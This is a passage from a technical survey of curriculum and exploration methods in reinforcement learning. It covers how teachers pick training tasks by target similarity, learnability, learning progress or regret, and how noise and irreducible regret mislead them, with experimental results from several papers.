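In the earlier example of five tasks, the stepping stone has a learnability of 0.16, while the coin flip and the unrelated skill each have 0.25. Suppose the stepping stone's similarity to the target is 0.5 and theirs is 0.1. The product of the first and third factors is 0.08 for the stepping stone and 0.025 for the other two. The stepping stone ranks first whenever its similarity is more than about 1.6 times theirs. This score can therefore correct the error that occurs with both learnability and learning progress, if the similarity values are right.

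In practice, the method, ProCuRL-Target, picks tasks at random with probabilities that rise with the three-part product. It uses the student's predictions of its return and sets the similarity to exp(−d), where d is the straight-line distance between the two tasks' settings. If the student has no chance on the target and its predicted return there is zero, the product is zero for every task and the teacher samples uniformly, although a network's prediction need not be exactly zero. The teacher also samples uniformly once the student has mastered the target. In Tzannetos and colleagues' experiments, it drifted back towards uniform sampling after success, while CURROT kept moving its tasks closer to the target.

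The most relevant test of a teacher among many distracting tasks used six kinds of grid puzzle. The target was to clear a blocked door, unlock it and pick up an object behind it. Three quarters of the 1,000 training tasks came from three other kinds of puzzle, which required skills the target doesn't need, such as crossing lava and dodging moving obstacles. On average over 20 runs, ProCuRL-Target did much better than all the other methods. But each task's settings were eight yes-or-no labels for the skills it required, such as avoiding lava or picking up a key, so the researchers had already told the teacher which tasks were relevant.

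In a separate test, the student had to reach positions very precisely, and walls made many of the goals impossible to reach. ProCuRL-Target again came first, and training only on the target tasks came last. ProCuRL-Target tied for first with a version without the two target factors on a simulated walker whose targets covered the whole task space evenly, as expected when every task is a target.

### Learning which tasks are similar

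Straight-line distance works for gates but fails in a maze, where two squares on opposite sides of a wall may be two units apart on the map and twenty steps apart on foot. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning* that this mismatch causes CURROT's goals to collect against the wall as they move towards the target. A student that has learned to reach those goals is no closer to finding the gap in it.

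Their method, ACRL, learns a new map of the tasks from the student's attempts. One network turns each step of an attempt (the state, action, reward and next state) into a bell curve in an abstract space, and the product of these curves gives the task's position. Two further networks have to reconstruct the next state and the reward from a position, so tasks with similar dynamics and rewards should end up near each other. Another network converts positions back into settings. The teacher can then choose a point between a solved task and the target,

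z′ = αz_target + (1 − α)z,

and turn z′ into a new task.

This requires at least one successful attempt at the target, which a student with a sparse reward may not have. So until the student does well enough on the target, ACRL takes the solved tasks nearest to the target on its map and makes small random changes to their settings. It places the target on the map using the student's best attempt so far, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this position is inaccurate early on.

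The experiments tested ACRL on eight grid mazes of increasing difficulty and a U-shaped maze with continuous movement. In the grid mazes, ACRL reached a return of 0.75 on the target sooner than the other methods, including CURROT, Goal GAN, ALP-GMM and Prioritized Level Replay, on average over five runs. The practice goals moved first to the gap in the wall and then through it. Picking up a key or opening a door also earned some reward, which made the targets easier to approach. Only a quarter of the training tasks came from ACRL's own list. The rest were uniform random draws, so ACRL depended heavily on the baseline it was compared with.

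Fang, Savarese and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Procedural Task Generation for Hard-Exploration Problems*, had already replaced distance with a learned judgement of similarity. Their method, APT-Gen, works as follows:

1. A generator network chooses the settings of a new task.
2. The student attempts the new task and the target task.
3. A discriminator network learns to tell from the record of an attempt which of the two tasks it came from.
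4. The generator learns to create tasks whose records the discriminator takes for the target's, while the student's average return on them stays above a threshold.

The objective has the same form as in self-paced learning:

maximise E[η], subject to E[return] ≥ δ,

where η is the probability, according to the discriminator, that an attempt came from the target. The teacher doesn't need to know the target's settings, and the target can even lie outside the task space.

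The tasks had 74 settings in a grid world and 31 in a simulation of a robot pushing objects, and the only positive reward came at the end of the full task. On all six target tasks, APT-Gen did better than uniform sampling, Goal GAN, ALP-GMM, three curiosity methods and direct training, although some of these methods came close on the easier targets. It also learned a robot task on a table whose shape the generator could not produce, because the generator imitated the scene with blocks and holes.

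In the hardest robot task, several objects stood between a can and its goal. The generated tasks began with an empty table and a short push. Next, one obstacle appeared and the goal area grew so that the student could still succeed. Later tasks added more obstacles and shrank the goal to its proper size. Fang and colleagues also tested each half of the objective alone. The tasks often became hard too quickly when chosen only by similarity, and too many were easy when chosen only by return. In both cases, the student learned the target less well than with the full method.

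The discriminator can only compare what the student experiences. If the student never reaches a locked door, a task with the door may look the same as one without it. Fang and colleagues accept this because they need the two tasks to match only under the current policy. As the student gets further, the discriminator has more to compare.

*Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite approach and looks for a measure that doesn't depend on the policy. It compares tasks by their structural causal models, which describe how the parts of an environment affect one another. But it estimates the differences between these models from observed attempts, so the student's behaviour may still affect the result.

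### Keeping the tasks possible and varied

Similarity is only one requirement for a useful task. Setter-solver, a method from 2020, trains a goal generator, or setter, to meet three others:

- Validity: the setter should produce goals that are possible. It learns to give high probability to goals like those the student, or solver, has already reached, including by accident.
- Feasibility: the goals should suit the student's current ability. A third network, the judge, predicts the chance of success, and the setter learns to produce goals at a requested level of difficulty. The requests vary at random, so practice includes both easy and hard goals.
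- Coverage: the goals should be as varied as possible, which keeps the setter from repeating a few that satisfy the other two requirements.

None of these three terms depends on a target. If the designers know which goals matter, they can add a fourth term that pulls the setter's goals towards the distribution of those goals, again using a discriminator and a Wasserstein distance. Early in training, this term can conflict with the feasibility term because the desired goals are still too hard.

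CURATE (Lee, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a recent method for the same problem of a difficult target distribution with sparse rewards. It matches the difficulty of the tasks to the student's current competence, and searches for a suitable curriculum while the student trains. The title of another paper on the method, *Exploration by Exploitation*, refers to a way to avoid needing a special exploration algorithm. A student that uses skills from easier tasks gets further in harder ones than one that acts at random, so it is more likely to find a reward.

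### Asking a model of human taste

Steering by a target requires someone to name one. Zhang and colleagues want agents that keep learning new skills indefinitely, so they have no fixed target to give the teacher. They argue that people often recognise what is worth learning without being able to define it, and that every formula for interestingness so far has led to pathological behaviour. Their method, OMNI, uses a language model to judge what is interesting, because language models are trained on a huge amount of human writing, which includes what people find interesting or boring.

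OMNI first scores tasks by learning progress. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the student's success rate on each task, adjusts both so that changes at low success rates count more, and takes the absolute difference between them. A language model then receives a description of the environment, the tasks the student already does well and the tasks to classify. OMNI multiplies the weight of each task that the model labels boring by 0.001.

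The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with the survival requirement removed. It had 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and 90 boring ones that repeated them with different numbers, such as collecting five pieces of wood. It also had 1,023 extremely hard tasks, which the student always failed by design. The second test used BabyAI, a small grid of rooms, with 1,364 kinds of instruction sequence.

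The third was AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. The language model GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the conditions for checking them. For a student who could find an apple, a knife and a potato but not pick anything up, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The table gives median results over ten runs.

| Result | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
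|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: interesting or boring tasks learned, out of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, out of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counts as learned when the agent's success rate reaches 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen. Agents trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect wood can also collect five pieces of it.

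In Crafter and BabyAI, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an oracle that followed their own definition of interesting, and the results were almost the same. OMNI kept its lead in Crafter when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks or renamed copies of them. These tests show that a language model can recognise repetition. Because the researchers created the boring tasks by copying or combining interesting ones, the tests hardly examine the more difficult judgement of which new skill will be useful later.

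The kitchen result doesn't separate GPT-4's taste in tasks from its sense of difficulty. The learning-progress baseline added random tasks with up to ten steps, most of them too hard, while GPT-4 had information about what the student could do and proposed suitable tasks. Each student was also tested only on tasks that its own method had chosen at some point.

In OMNI-EPIC, the 2024 successor to OMNI, a language model writes the code for new environments and their rewards, so tasks are not restricted to one environment. The language model draws on an archive of tasks that earlier students learned or failed to learn. A model of interestingness then compares each new task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little.

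### Human taste and machine learners

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that humans and machines do not necessarily learn from the same tasks. A person finds collecting five pieces of wood boring because the step from one piece to five is obvious, but a network that starts with no concept of number might learn something from it. A task that interests people because it builds on what they know may also be useless to an agent without that knowledge.

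The best reply is that OMNI measures learning progress from the student itself and uses the judge only to decide whether a learnable skill is worth having. A task that interests people but teaches this student nothing therefore gets little practice. People's views on which skills are worth having are relevant when they will use the trained agent. A language model might also help identify promising tasks that the success rate doesn't reveal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a student that has not yet succeeded at peeling an egg may just need more attempts if it can already handle other delicate objects.

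This reply is weaker for tasks that the judge wrongly rejects. If learning progress alone would give a task 10% of the practice, and the judge approves of all the others, a "boring" verdict cuts the task's share to about 0.01%. The student then gets almost no practice that could show the task was useful. Zhang and colleagues also expect any such judge to become unreliable once a task generator is optimized for its approval, and propose correcting the judge with regular human feedback.

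A judgement of what is interesting cannot replace a target either. The goal stated in OMNI's prompt is as many interestingly different skills as possible. In the five-task example, the unrelated skill may well be interesting. If it is, OMNI would still choose it first, because it shows more learning progress than the stepping stone.

### Stepping stones that don't look like the target

Lehman and Stanley's argument for novelty search also applies to teachers that follow a target. If the useful intermediate tasks look nothing like the goal, a teacher that selects for similarity to the goal will skip them. ProCuRL-Target's similarity score falls quickly with distance, from 0.37 at a distance of 1 to 0.05 at a distance of 3. Even with the maximum learnability, an intermediate task at distance 3 scores lower than a task at distance 1 that the student solves only 4% of the time.

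Both authors also worked on OMNI, which also avoids a fixed objective but narrows the search using human judgement, as learned by a language model. The model learned from what people have already written, so it may still undervalue a stepping stone that nobody has recognised yet.

The objection is strongest when the measure of similarity is crude. In APT-Gen's hardest robot task, the student had to push the can away from its goal to let an obstacle past, then push it back. A reward for moving the can closer to the goal would have penalised the first move. APT-Gen still taught the manoeuvre, because it compared whole tasks and let the student find its own solution. Random draws, which make up three quarters of ACRL's practice, also give the teacher a chance to find useful tasks that its measure would miss.

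How much a teacher benefits from information about the target depends on the other tasks in the task space. When the targets were narrow gates in two different places, ProCuRL-Target without its target factors learned faster at first than the full method, because it gradually chose harder gates until it reached the target ones. The full method later overtook it. In the grid puzzles, where most tasks trained other skills, the version without the target factors was far behind the full method.

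## Can the scores tell what is learnable from noise?

In the coin-flip task, the student can't predict the next flip because the uncertainty is irreducible (or aleatoric), meaning that no amount of data removes it. Reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty goes away as the student learns, so a good teacher looks for tasks that have plenty of it. But a single surprising outcome looks the same in both cases. Many repetitions would distinguish them, but only after the student has already put in the practice.

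### Why prediction error rewards randomness

Burda and colleagues define surprise as −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the agent's model gave to the outcome x. They point out that even a perfect model would not end the surprise. If the model knows the exact probability of every outcome, the average surprise is

−Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is the entropy of the transition. In bits, this is 0 for a certain outcome, 1 for a fair coin, about 2.6 for a die, and 10,000 for a screen of 10,000 random black or white dots. An agent with nothing left to learn would therefore earn the most reward in front of the screen. Squared prediction error has the same flaw. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss.

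Burda and colleagues add that the same problem can arise in an environment that isn't truly random if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple, or information is hidden from the agent. For example, the order of a shuffled deck is fixed, but a player who can't see it is surprised by every card.

Burda and colleagues did not observe the effect in their games, so they built a test for it. They added a television to their nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed the curious agents' learning with both random features and inverse-dynamics features. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, but only after much longer training.

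Inverse-dynamics features were supposed to exclude this kind of distraction, since they only need to encode what helps identify the agent's action. If a television changes channel by itself, the features can leave out the picture. But if the agent has the remote control, a sudden change of picture is the best clue that it pressed the button, so the features have to encode something about the picture. The forward model then has to predict those features and can't, because the next channel is random. Inverse-dynamics features can therefore filter out noise that the agent cannot affect, but not noise that it triggers, while random features filter out neither kind.

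### Subtracting the predictable part of the error

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and take it away. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard result that splits a model's expected squared error into three parts:

- noise, the randomness of the outcome itself
- bias, the error that remains when the model's predictions are averaged over many possible training sets
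- variance, the amount by which the prediction depends on which data the model happened to see.

An agent should explore where the variance component of its prediction error is high, because more data reduces variance. But it observes only the total error, which can be large because of noise or bias alone.

Their network makes two predictions for each pixel of the next image: its value ŝ, and the squared error σ̂² to expect. Training minimises

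(s − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²,

where s is the true value and λ is a setting. A larger σ̂² shrinks the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the two balance when σ̂² equals the average squared error. The intrinsic reward is the average over all pixels of

(s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²,

where η sets how much of the predicted error to subtract. For a pixel that is black or white at random, ŝ settles at 0.5 and σ̂² at 0.25, so with η = 1 the average reward is zero.

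Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tried this on MNIST handwritten digits. The network had to predict the same image again after a zero, and a randomly chosen digit from two to nine after a one. Ordinary prediction error stayed much higher for the ones, but the new reward ended up equal for both.

They then tested agents in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one action only filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. When this action was available, agents that sought ordinary prediction error visited far fewer states, while agents that subtracted the predicted noise were almost unaffected.

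In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. When this action was unavailable, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than the new method, which predicts raw pixels. When it was available, both were drawn to the noise, and the new method did significantly better than either. Random network distillation avoids random targets, but every new photograph is still an unfamiliar input, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that enough photographs keep the agent drawn to the noise. In these two games they set η to 2, so noise that the network has learned to expect earns a negative reward.

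They also found a trap that was already part of a game, *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite on police cars. Leaving a maze puts the banks in new random positions. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or the banks' new positions. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. Subtracting predicted noise made the agent explore more of the maze and score fewer points. The game score, which Burda and colleagues used to measure how well curiosity works, can therefore rise because the agent is stuck.

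σ̂² may include learnable error as well as irreducible noise. On an unfamiliar transition, the network can reduce its loss by raising σ̂² instead of improving its prediction, and the agent then gets less reward for a transition that is learnable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates the two imperfectly, and that the estimates may become less reliable the further the agent goes from its earlier experience.

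### Disagreement between models

Another method trains several models on the agent's experience and rewards it where their predictions disagree. The bonus is

Var_i[f_i(s, a)],

the variance of the models' predictions for action a in state s. On a transition the agent has rarely tried, the models make different guesses. With more data, they converge on the right answer if there is one. If the outcome is random, they converge on its average. All of them eventually predict 0.5 for the coin, so their disagreement disappears although each still has a squared error of 0.25.

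The models' predictions converge only gradually. If each model had learned from its own 25 tosses of a fair coin, the variance between their predictions would still be about 0.25/25 = 0.01. Predictions for a television with thousands of possible pictures take much longer to converge, and until they do, the agent earns a bonus for watching it.

### Rewarding the improvement itself

Schmidhuber's answer to the noisy TV was to reward the reduction in error instead of the error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, turn this into a practical bonus for agents that see images. Their method, learning-progress monitoring, works as follows:

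1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent records ε, the logarithm of its squared error.
2. At regular intervals, the agent updates the model with its latest experience.
3. A second network, the error model g, learns from recent records how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would be expected to make.
4. The bonus is the expected old error minus the actual new one, r = g(o, a) − ε, where o is the observation and a the action.

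Halving the error gives a bonus of about 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. On pure noise, the expected error is the same before and after the update, so the bonus averages zero.

A simpler design would keep the old dynamics model and test it and the new one on the same transition. Hou and colleagues prove that comparing with a single old model can give a negative bonus even when the agent has gained information. They also prove that their own bonus is at least proportional to the information gained and, under certain conditions, is zero only when the agent has learned nothing. This only sets a minimum for the bonus, so the agent can still get a large bonus for a small gain. The proofs assume that the noise has a simple bell-shaped distribution.

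On the noisy digits, the new bonus fell to zero for both predictable and random transitions after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two kinds of transition differently, so an agent would have spent some time on the noise.

Hou and colleagues also tested agents in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states and no task reward. Agents that used learning-progress monitoring visited 1,434 states when one wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when the idle action brought up a random photograph, more than agents using any other method in either condition. Without noise, they visited about 1,269 states, and agents using the best method visited 1,276. Agents using learning-progress monitoring therefore covered more of the maze with noise than without. This difference is unexplained, and it is larger than their average lead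 of 7.6% over the next-best method.

A comparison on MountainCar, a control task with a weak car in a valley, is more revealing. Agents had an extra action that froze the car and showed them random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions of the state space that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
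| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Inverse-dynamics curiosity collapsed, as expected with noise that the agent triggers. Adding noise hurt learning-progress monitoring the least, but it scored well below ensemble disagreement without noise, so it is a worse choice for noise-free environments. Its six-point lead with noise is uncertain because its results had a standard deviation of almost 15 points across runs. Subtracting predicted noise did badly in both conditions, although it had worked well in its own paper's tests.

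### Disagreement without double counting

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, return to ensembles. Their agents learn a model of the world and plan by imagining sequences of about 15 steps. Plain disagreement scores each imagined step separately, so a plan can collect the same bonus again and again by staying at one uncertain corridor junction. Their conditional information gain pays less for uncertainty that the plan has already covered. The reward at step t is

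r_t = log(K_t + σ²d − R_t).

K_t is the disagreement between the models at that step, and R_t is the part of that disagreement that earlier steps account for. The noise level σ²d comes from the models' typical prediction errors, where d is the number of dimensions in the learned state.

Suppose the disagreement is 1 at each of two steps and the noise level is 0.1. If the models disagree in exactly the same way at both steps, R_t is 0.91 at the second step, and the reward there is log 0.19, or −1.66. If they disagree in unrelated ways, R_t is zero and the reward is log 1.1, or 0.10. The noise level also keeps disagreements smaller than the models' usual errors from affecting the reward much. But it is a single figure for the whole environment, so it can't identify which transitions are random. To identify them, the method still relies on the models coming to agree.

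Joseph and colleagues tested seven exploration methods without task reward on twelve tasks, five of which let the agent trigger noise. In three grid worlds with noise, only conditional information gain and plain ensemble disagreement still solved an appreciable number of tasks, and conditional information gain solved more in all three. The other methods, including random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity, dropped to almost zero. One of them did so even though its score included ensemble disagreement, multiplied by a bonus for variety within an episode.

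The results in continuous control were less clear-cut. On a maze for a four-legged robot, conditional information gain kept nearly all its coverage when the researchers added noise, while plain disagreement lost some. That loss weakens the paper's claim that both are immune to such noise by construction. On a button puzzle, noise did little harm to random network distillation, and the multiplied bonus did better with noise than without, which Joseph and colleagues cannot fully explain. They ran each method five times per task and used only short imagined plans.

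### Distraction and success

An agent can waste a lot of time on noise and still learn its task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares random network distillation with an algorithm that is given a goal and uses no novelty bonus, so it doesn't reward the agent for observations that are unfamiliar only because they are random. The algorithm learns representations of states and moves the agent towards states that resemble the goal. At first, most states do. Whenever the agent visits a state without finding the goal, training makes that state resemble the goal less, so the agent moves on.

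Both agents had to cross a maze of four rooms, from the top left to the bottom right. In the bottom-left room, an extra coordinate took a new random value at every step, and the agents could not influence it. The agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the other agent, even after it had found the goal. It visited 91% of the cells on a map that included the extra coordinate, while the other agent visited 36%.

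Yet its success rate, 90% without noise, fell by only about 11%. The rival's rate, 98% without noise, fell by about 8%, but the averages cover as few as five runs, so the difference between the two drops means little. The test was also mild, because the noise filled only one of four rooms, the agent couldn't summon it at will, and the reward for reaching the goal had twice the weight of the bonus. The same bonus failed almost completely in Joseph and colleagues' test, where agents could trigger noise at any time and had no task reward to draw them away from it.

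### Winning by luck

Difficulty scores have the same weakness, although they measure success and not surprise. The coin flip has the highest possible learnability, p(1 − p) = 0.25, because that formula measures how much the reward varies without regard to why. Suppose action a succeeds with probability q(a), and the student chooses its actions at random according to its current policy. The variance of the reward then splits into two parts:

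p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q),

where the average E and the variance Var are over the student's choice of action. E[q(1 − q)] is luck, the variation that remains when the student repeats the same action. Var(q) is the difference that the choice of action makes, and it is the only part that the student can learn from. For a coin flip, every guess has q = 0.5, so luck contributes 0.25 and choice contributes zero. For a box with two buttons, one of which always opens it, a student that presses at random gets zero from luck and 0.25 from choice. Learnability gives both tasks the same score.

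Besides wasting time, the coin flip harms training. If four of eight guesses win, GRPO without the division by standard deviation gives each winning guess an advantage of 0.5 and each losing guess −0.5. The update then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it happened to do in the four lucky attempts. These changes cancel on average over many tosses, but each one disturbs the model. A filter that discards groups with identical rewards would keep this group because its rewards differ.

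In language-model training, the answer to a problem is usually fixed, so luck enters by other routes. Some simple calculations illustrate three of them:

- Guessable answers. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, which gives the question the maximum learnability. Training can teach it the answer to that one question without improving its reasoning.
- Unreliable checkers. If a checker rejects 30% of correct answers at random, a problem that the model has completely mastered has a success rate of 0.7 and a learnability of 0.21. Further practice never lowers that score to zero.
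- Wrong labels. If the stored answer is wrong and the model always gives the right one, its success rate is zero and the teacher drops the problem. If the model makes the same mistake as the label half the time, the problem gets the highest priority, and training reinforces the mistake.

How much this matters depends on how common such problems are, which the calculations don't show. The teacher could estimate the luck term by sending the same answer to the checker several times. This would reveal a checker that behaves randomly, but not a guessable question or a wrong label, because in those cases the repeated answer gets the same verdict every time.

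### Regret that no student can remove

True regret is zero for the plain coin flip, but it can stay positive when the teacher fixes the outcome as part of the level and hides it from the student. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that the student can't tell apart, one with the goal on the left and the other with it on the right. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong side earns −1.

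Regret compares the student with the best policy for each level separately, and that policy always turns the correct way and earns 1. A student that turns left with probability q has a regret of 2(1 − q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. Guessing with q = 0.5 gives a regret of 1 on both levels, and no training can bring the larger regret below 1.

Now suppose the task space also contains ordinary mazes, which the student can see and learn to solve. Reaching the exit earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing, so regret in these mazes is at most 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never chooses the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The guarantee of minimax regret still holds, but it is almost useless. A student that guesses in the T-mazes has the lowest possible worst-case regret even if it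 fails every ordinary maze, because failing those gives a regret of 0.9, which is less than the regret of 1 from guessing in the T-mazes.

They tested this with a version of Prioritized Level Replay that used exact regret instead of an estimate. Given both T-mazes and ordinary mazes, it trained the student almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on the ordinary ones. When the teacher could blindfold the student, it did so on almost every training level, although the student still solved many of the test mazes.

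In another experiment, the student had to choose the one correct lever out of 64. The correct lever earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but the teacher multiplied these rewards by ten when it hid the answer. Random guessing when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible play when it is visible has a regret of 2. A student trained by Prioritized Level Replay chose the correct lever about once in 64 attempts when the answer was hidden, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed when it could see the answer.

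### Setting the hopeless levels aside

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose, ReMiDi, runs the search for high-regret levels several times:

1. The teacher looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the student trains on them until its worst-case regret stops falling.
2. The student's behaviour is then fixed for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
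3. The teacher searches again, but only among levels that the student can tell apart from the earlier ones, and the student learns only from the parts that look different.
4. The process repeats until no levels are left or, in practice, for a small number of rounds.

In the example, the first round ends with a student that guesses in the T-mazes. The second round excludes these mazes, so the ordinary mazes have the highest regret and the student learns to solve them. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if every round reaches equilibrium, the student keeps its original worst-case guarantee. Each new round can reduce the worst regret on the remaining levels but cannot increase it.

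ReMiDi did better than Prioritized Level Replay in both maze experiments and chose the correct lever whenever it was visible. The researchers also tested four simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk despite disturbances to its movements, and on others it had to guess an arbitrary hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return over ten runs when the robots then had to walk without disturbances.

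| Robot | Prioritized Level Replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

A teacher that chose the levels with the lowest returns did about as badly as Prioritized Level Replay.

Beukman and colleagues designed all these experiments to contain irreducible regret, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level, and another is that practical teachers use imperfect estimates of regret, which are less prone to the problem. But those estimates don't always help. A student that correctly expects to win half its T-mazes still does better than it predicted every time it wins, so its positive value loss stays above zero on average.

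ReMiDi also requires determining whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but they acknowledge that it may be impractical elsewhere. A teacher that followed learning progress wouldn't need this information. Once the student is guessing in the T-mazes, its average return there stops changing, so its true progress is zero, although the teacher would need many attempts to measure that reliably.

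## Do difficulty scores find the right tasks and beat random sampling?

Teachers that select levels by regret rarely have access to the best policy for a level, so they have to estimate regret from the student's attempts. Whether such a teacher beats uniform sampling depends on whether its estimates identify the right levels and how many useful levels uniform sampling would find anyway.

### Two estimates of regret

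One common estimate is positive value loss (PVL), the average amount by which an attempt went better than the student predicted. The other, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), replaces the unknown best return with R_max, the highest return the student has ever obtained on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)).

T is the length of the attempt, and V(o_t) is the student's prediction of its remaining reward, given its observation o_t at step t.

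A simple calculation shows how much these scores depend on V. Suppose each level consists of one decision that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the student correctly predicts its success rate p, so V = p. It succeeds with probability p, and each success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p), which is learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − p on any level the student has solved at least once, which is the true regret if perfect play always succeeds. Now suppose the student cannot tell the levels apart and predicts 0.7 on all of them.

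| Success rate | PVL, correct predictions | PVL, always predicting 0.7 | MaxMC, correct predictions | MaxMC, always predicting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |

With the constant prediction, positive value loss is proportional to the success rate, so it ranks the mastered level first. Maximum Monte Carlo can only separate levels the student has solved from levels it hasn't.

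### What the estimates select

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked the estimates in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot drives to a goal through an 11-by-11-metre map that can be up to 60% wall. The robot knows the direction of the goal but not the map, and its range sensor reaches only six metres. The researchers ran their best student from Prioritized Level Replay with maximum Monte Carlo on random levels and kept 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate. They then ran the student on those levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

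Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that mastered levels ranked alongside levels the student was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's value estimates cause these problems, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict how well an attempt will go.

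They also recorded which levels the teachers stored during training. The table gives averages over training and three runs, with random draws for comparison.

| Source of levels | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Prioritized Level Replay, PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Prioritized Level Replay, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
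| Highest p(1 − p) | 0.59 | 0.22 |

A learnability of 0.01 means that the student almost always solved a level or almost always failed it. Compared with a random draw, the earlier methods stored fewer levels that the student almost always failed, but more that it had already mastered. As a result, much of the training taught the student little.

Regret itself worked better as a score than the estimates of it. In a solvable JaxNav level the best policy always succeeds, so regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. A teacher that used this score and drew only from levels known to be solvable matched the teacher that used learnability. Without that restriction it performed poorly, because 1 − p is highest on impossible levels. Even exact regret fails in the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, so the result applies to task spaces where one policy can do well on every level.

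### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability, drops regret and measures p directly. With its default settings it works as follows:

1. The teacher draws 5,000 random levels, and the student attempts them for 2,000 steps each without training.
2. The teacher calculates p(1 − p) for each level and stores the 1,000 highest.
3. For the next 50 updates, the student trains on batches of 256 levels, half from the store and half newly drawn at random.
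4. The teacher empties the store and starts again with the current student.

The usual test for such methods is a small set of hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary and that the mazes don't test whether the student copes with its worst cases. They instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each student ten times on every level, and picked out the α% on which that student did worst. A level can end up in this group through bad luck, so they ran the student on the group again and reported only the new success rate, a measure called the conditional value at risk.

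They compared the method with uniform sampling, Prioritized Level Replay and, where it was applicable, ACCEL in four settings:

- JaxNav with one robot. All methods had about the same average success over the 10,000 levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α.
- JaxNav with four robots. The earlier methods failed to beat uniform sampling. Sampling for Learnability beat them all, on both hand-designed and random maps.
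- Minigrid, a set of grid mazes. Most methods scored about the same on hand-designed mazes, while Sampling for Learnability was significantly better on the worst random ones.
- XLand-Minigrid, where three million tasks each combine a goal with their own rules. Sampling for Learnability beat Prioritized Level Replay and uniform sampling on both the worst tasks and the average return.

The averages come from ten runs in single-robot JaxNav and Minigrid and five in the other two tests. In the four-robot test, every method got the same number of updates, but some took longer. On one type of graphics card, a run took about 25 hours with Sampling for Learnability and 18 with ACCEL, so part of Sampling for Learnability's lead there may come from the extra computation. In single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, the researchers shortened its training to compensate. Its advantage also depended on difficult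 levels. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, all the methods did about equally well.

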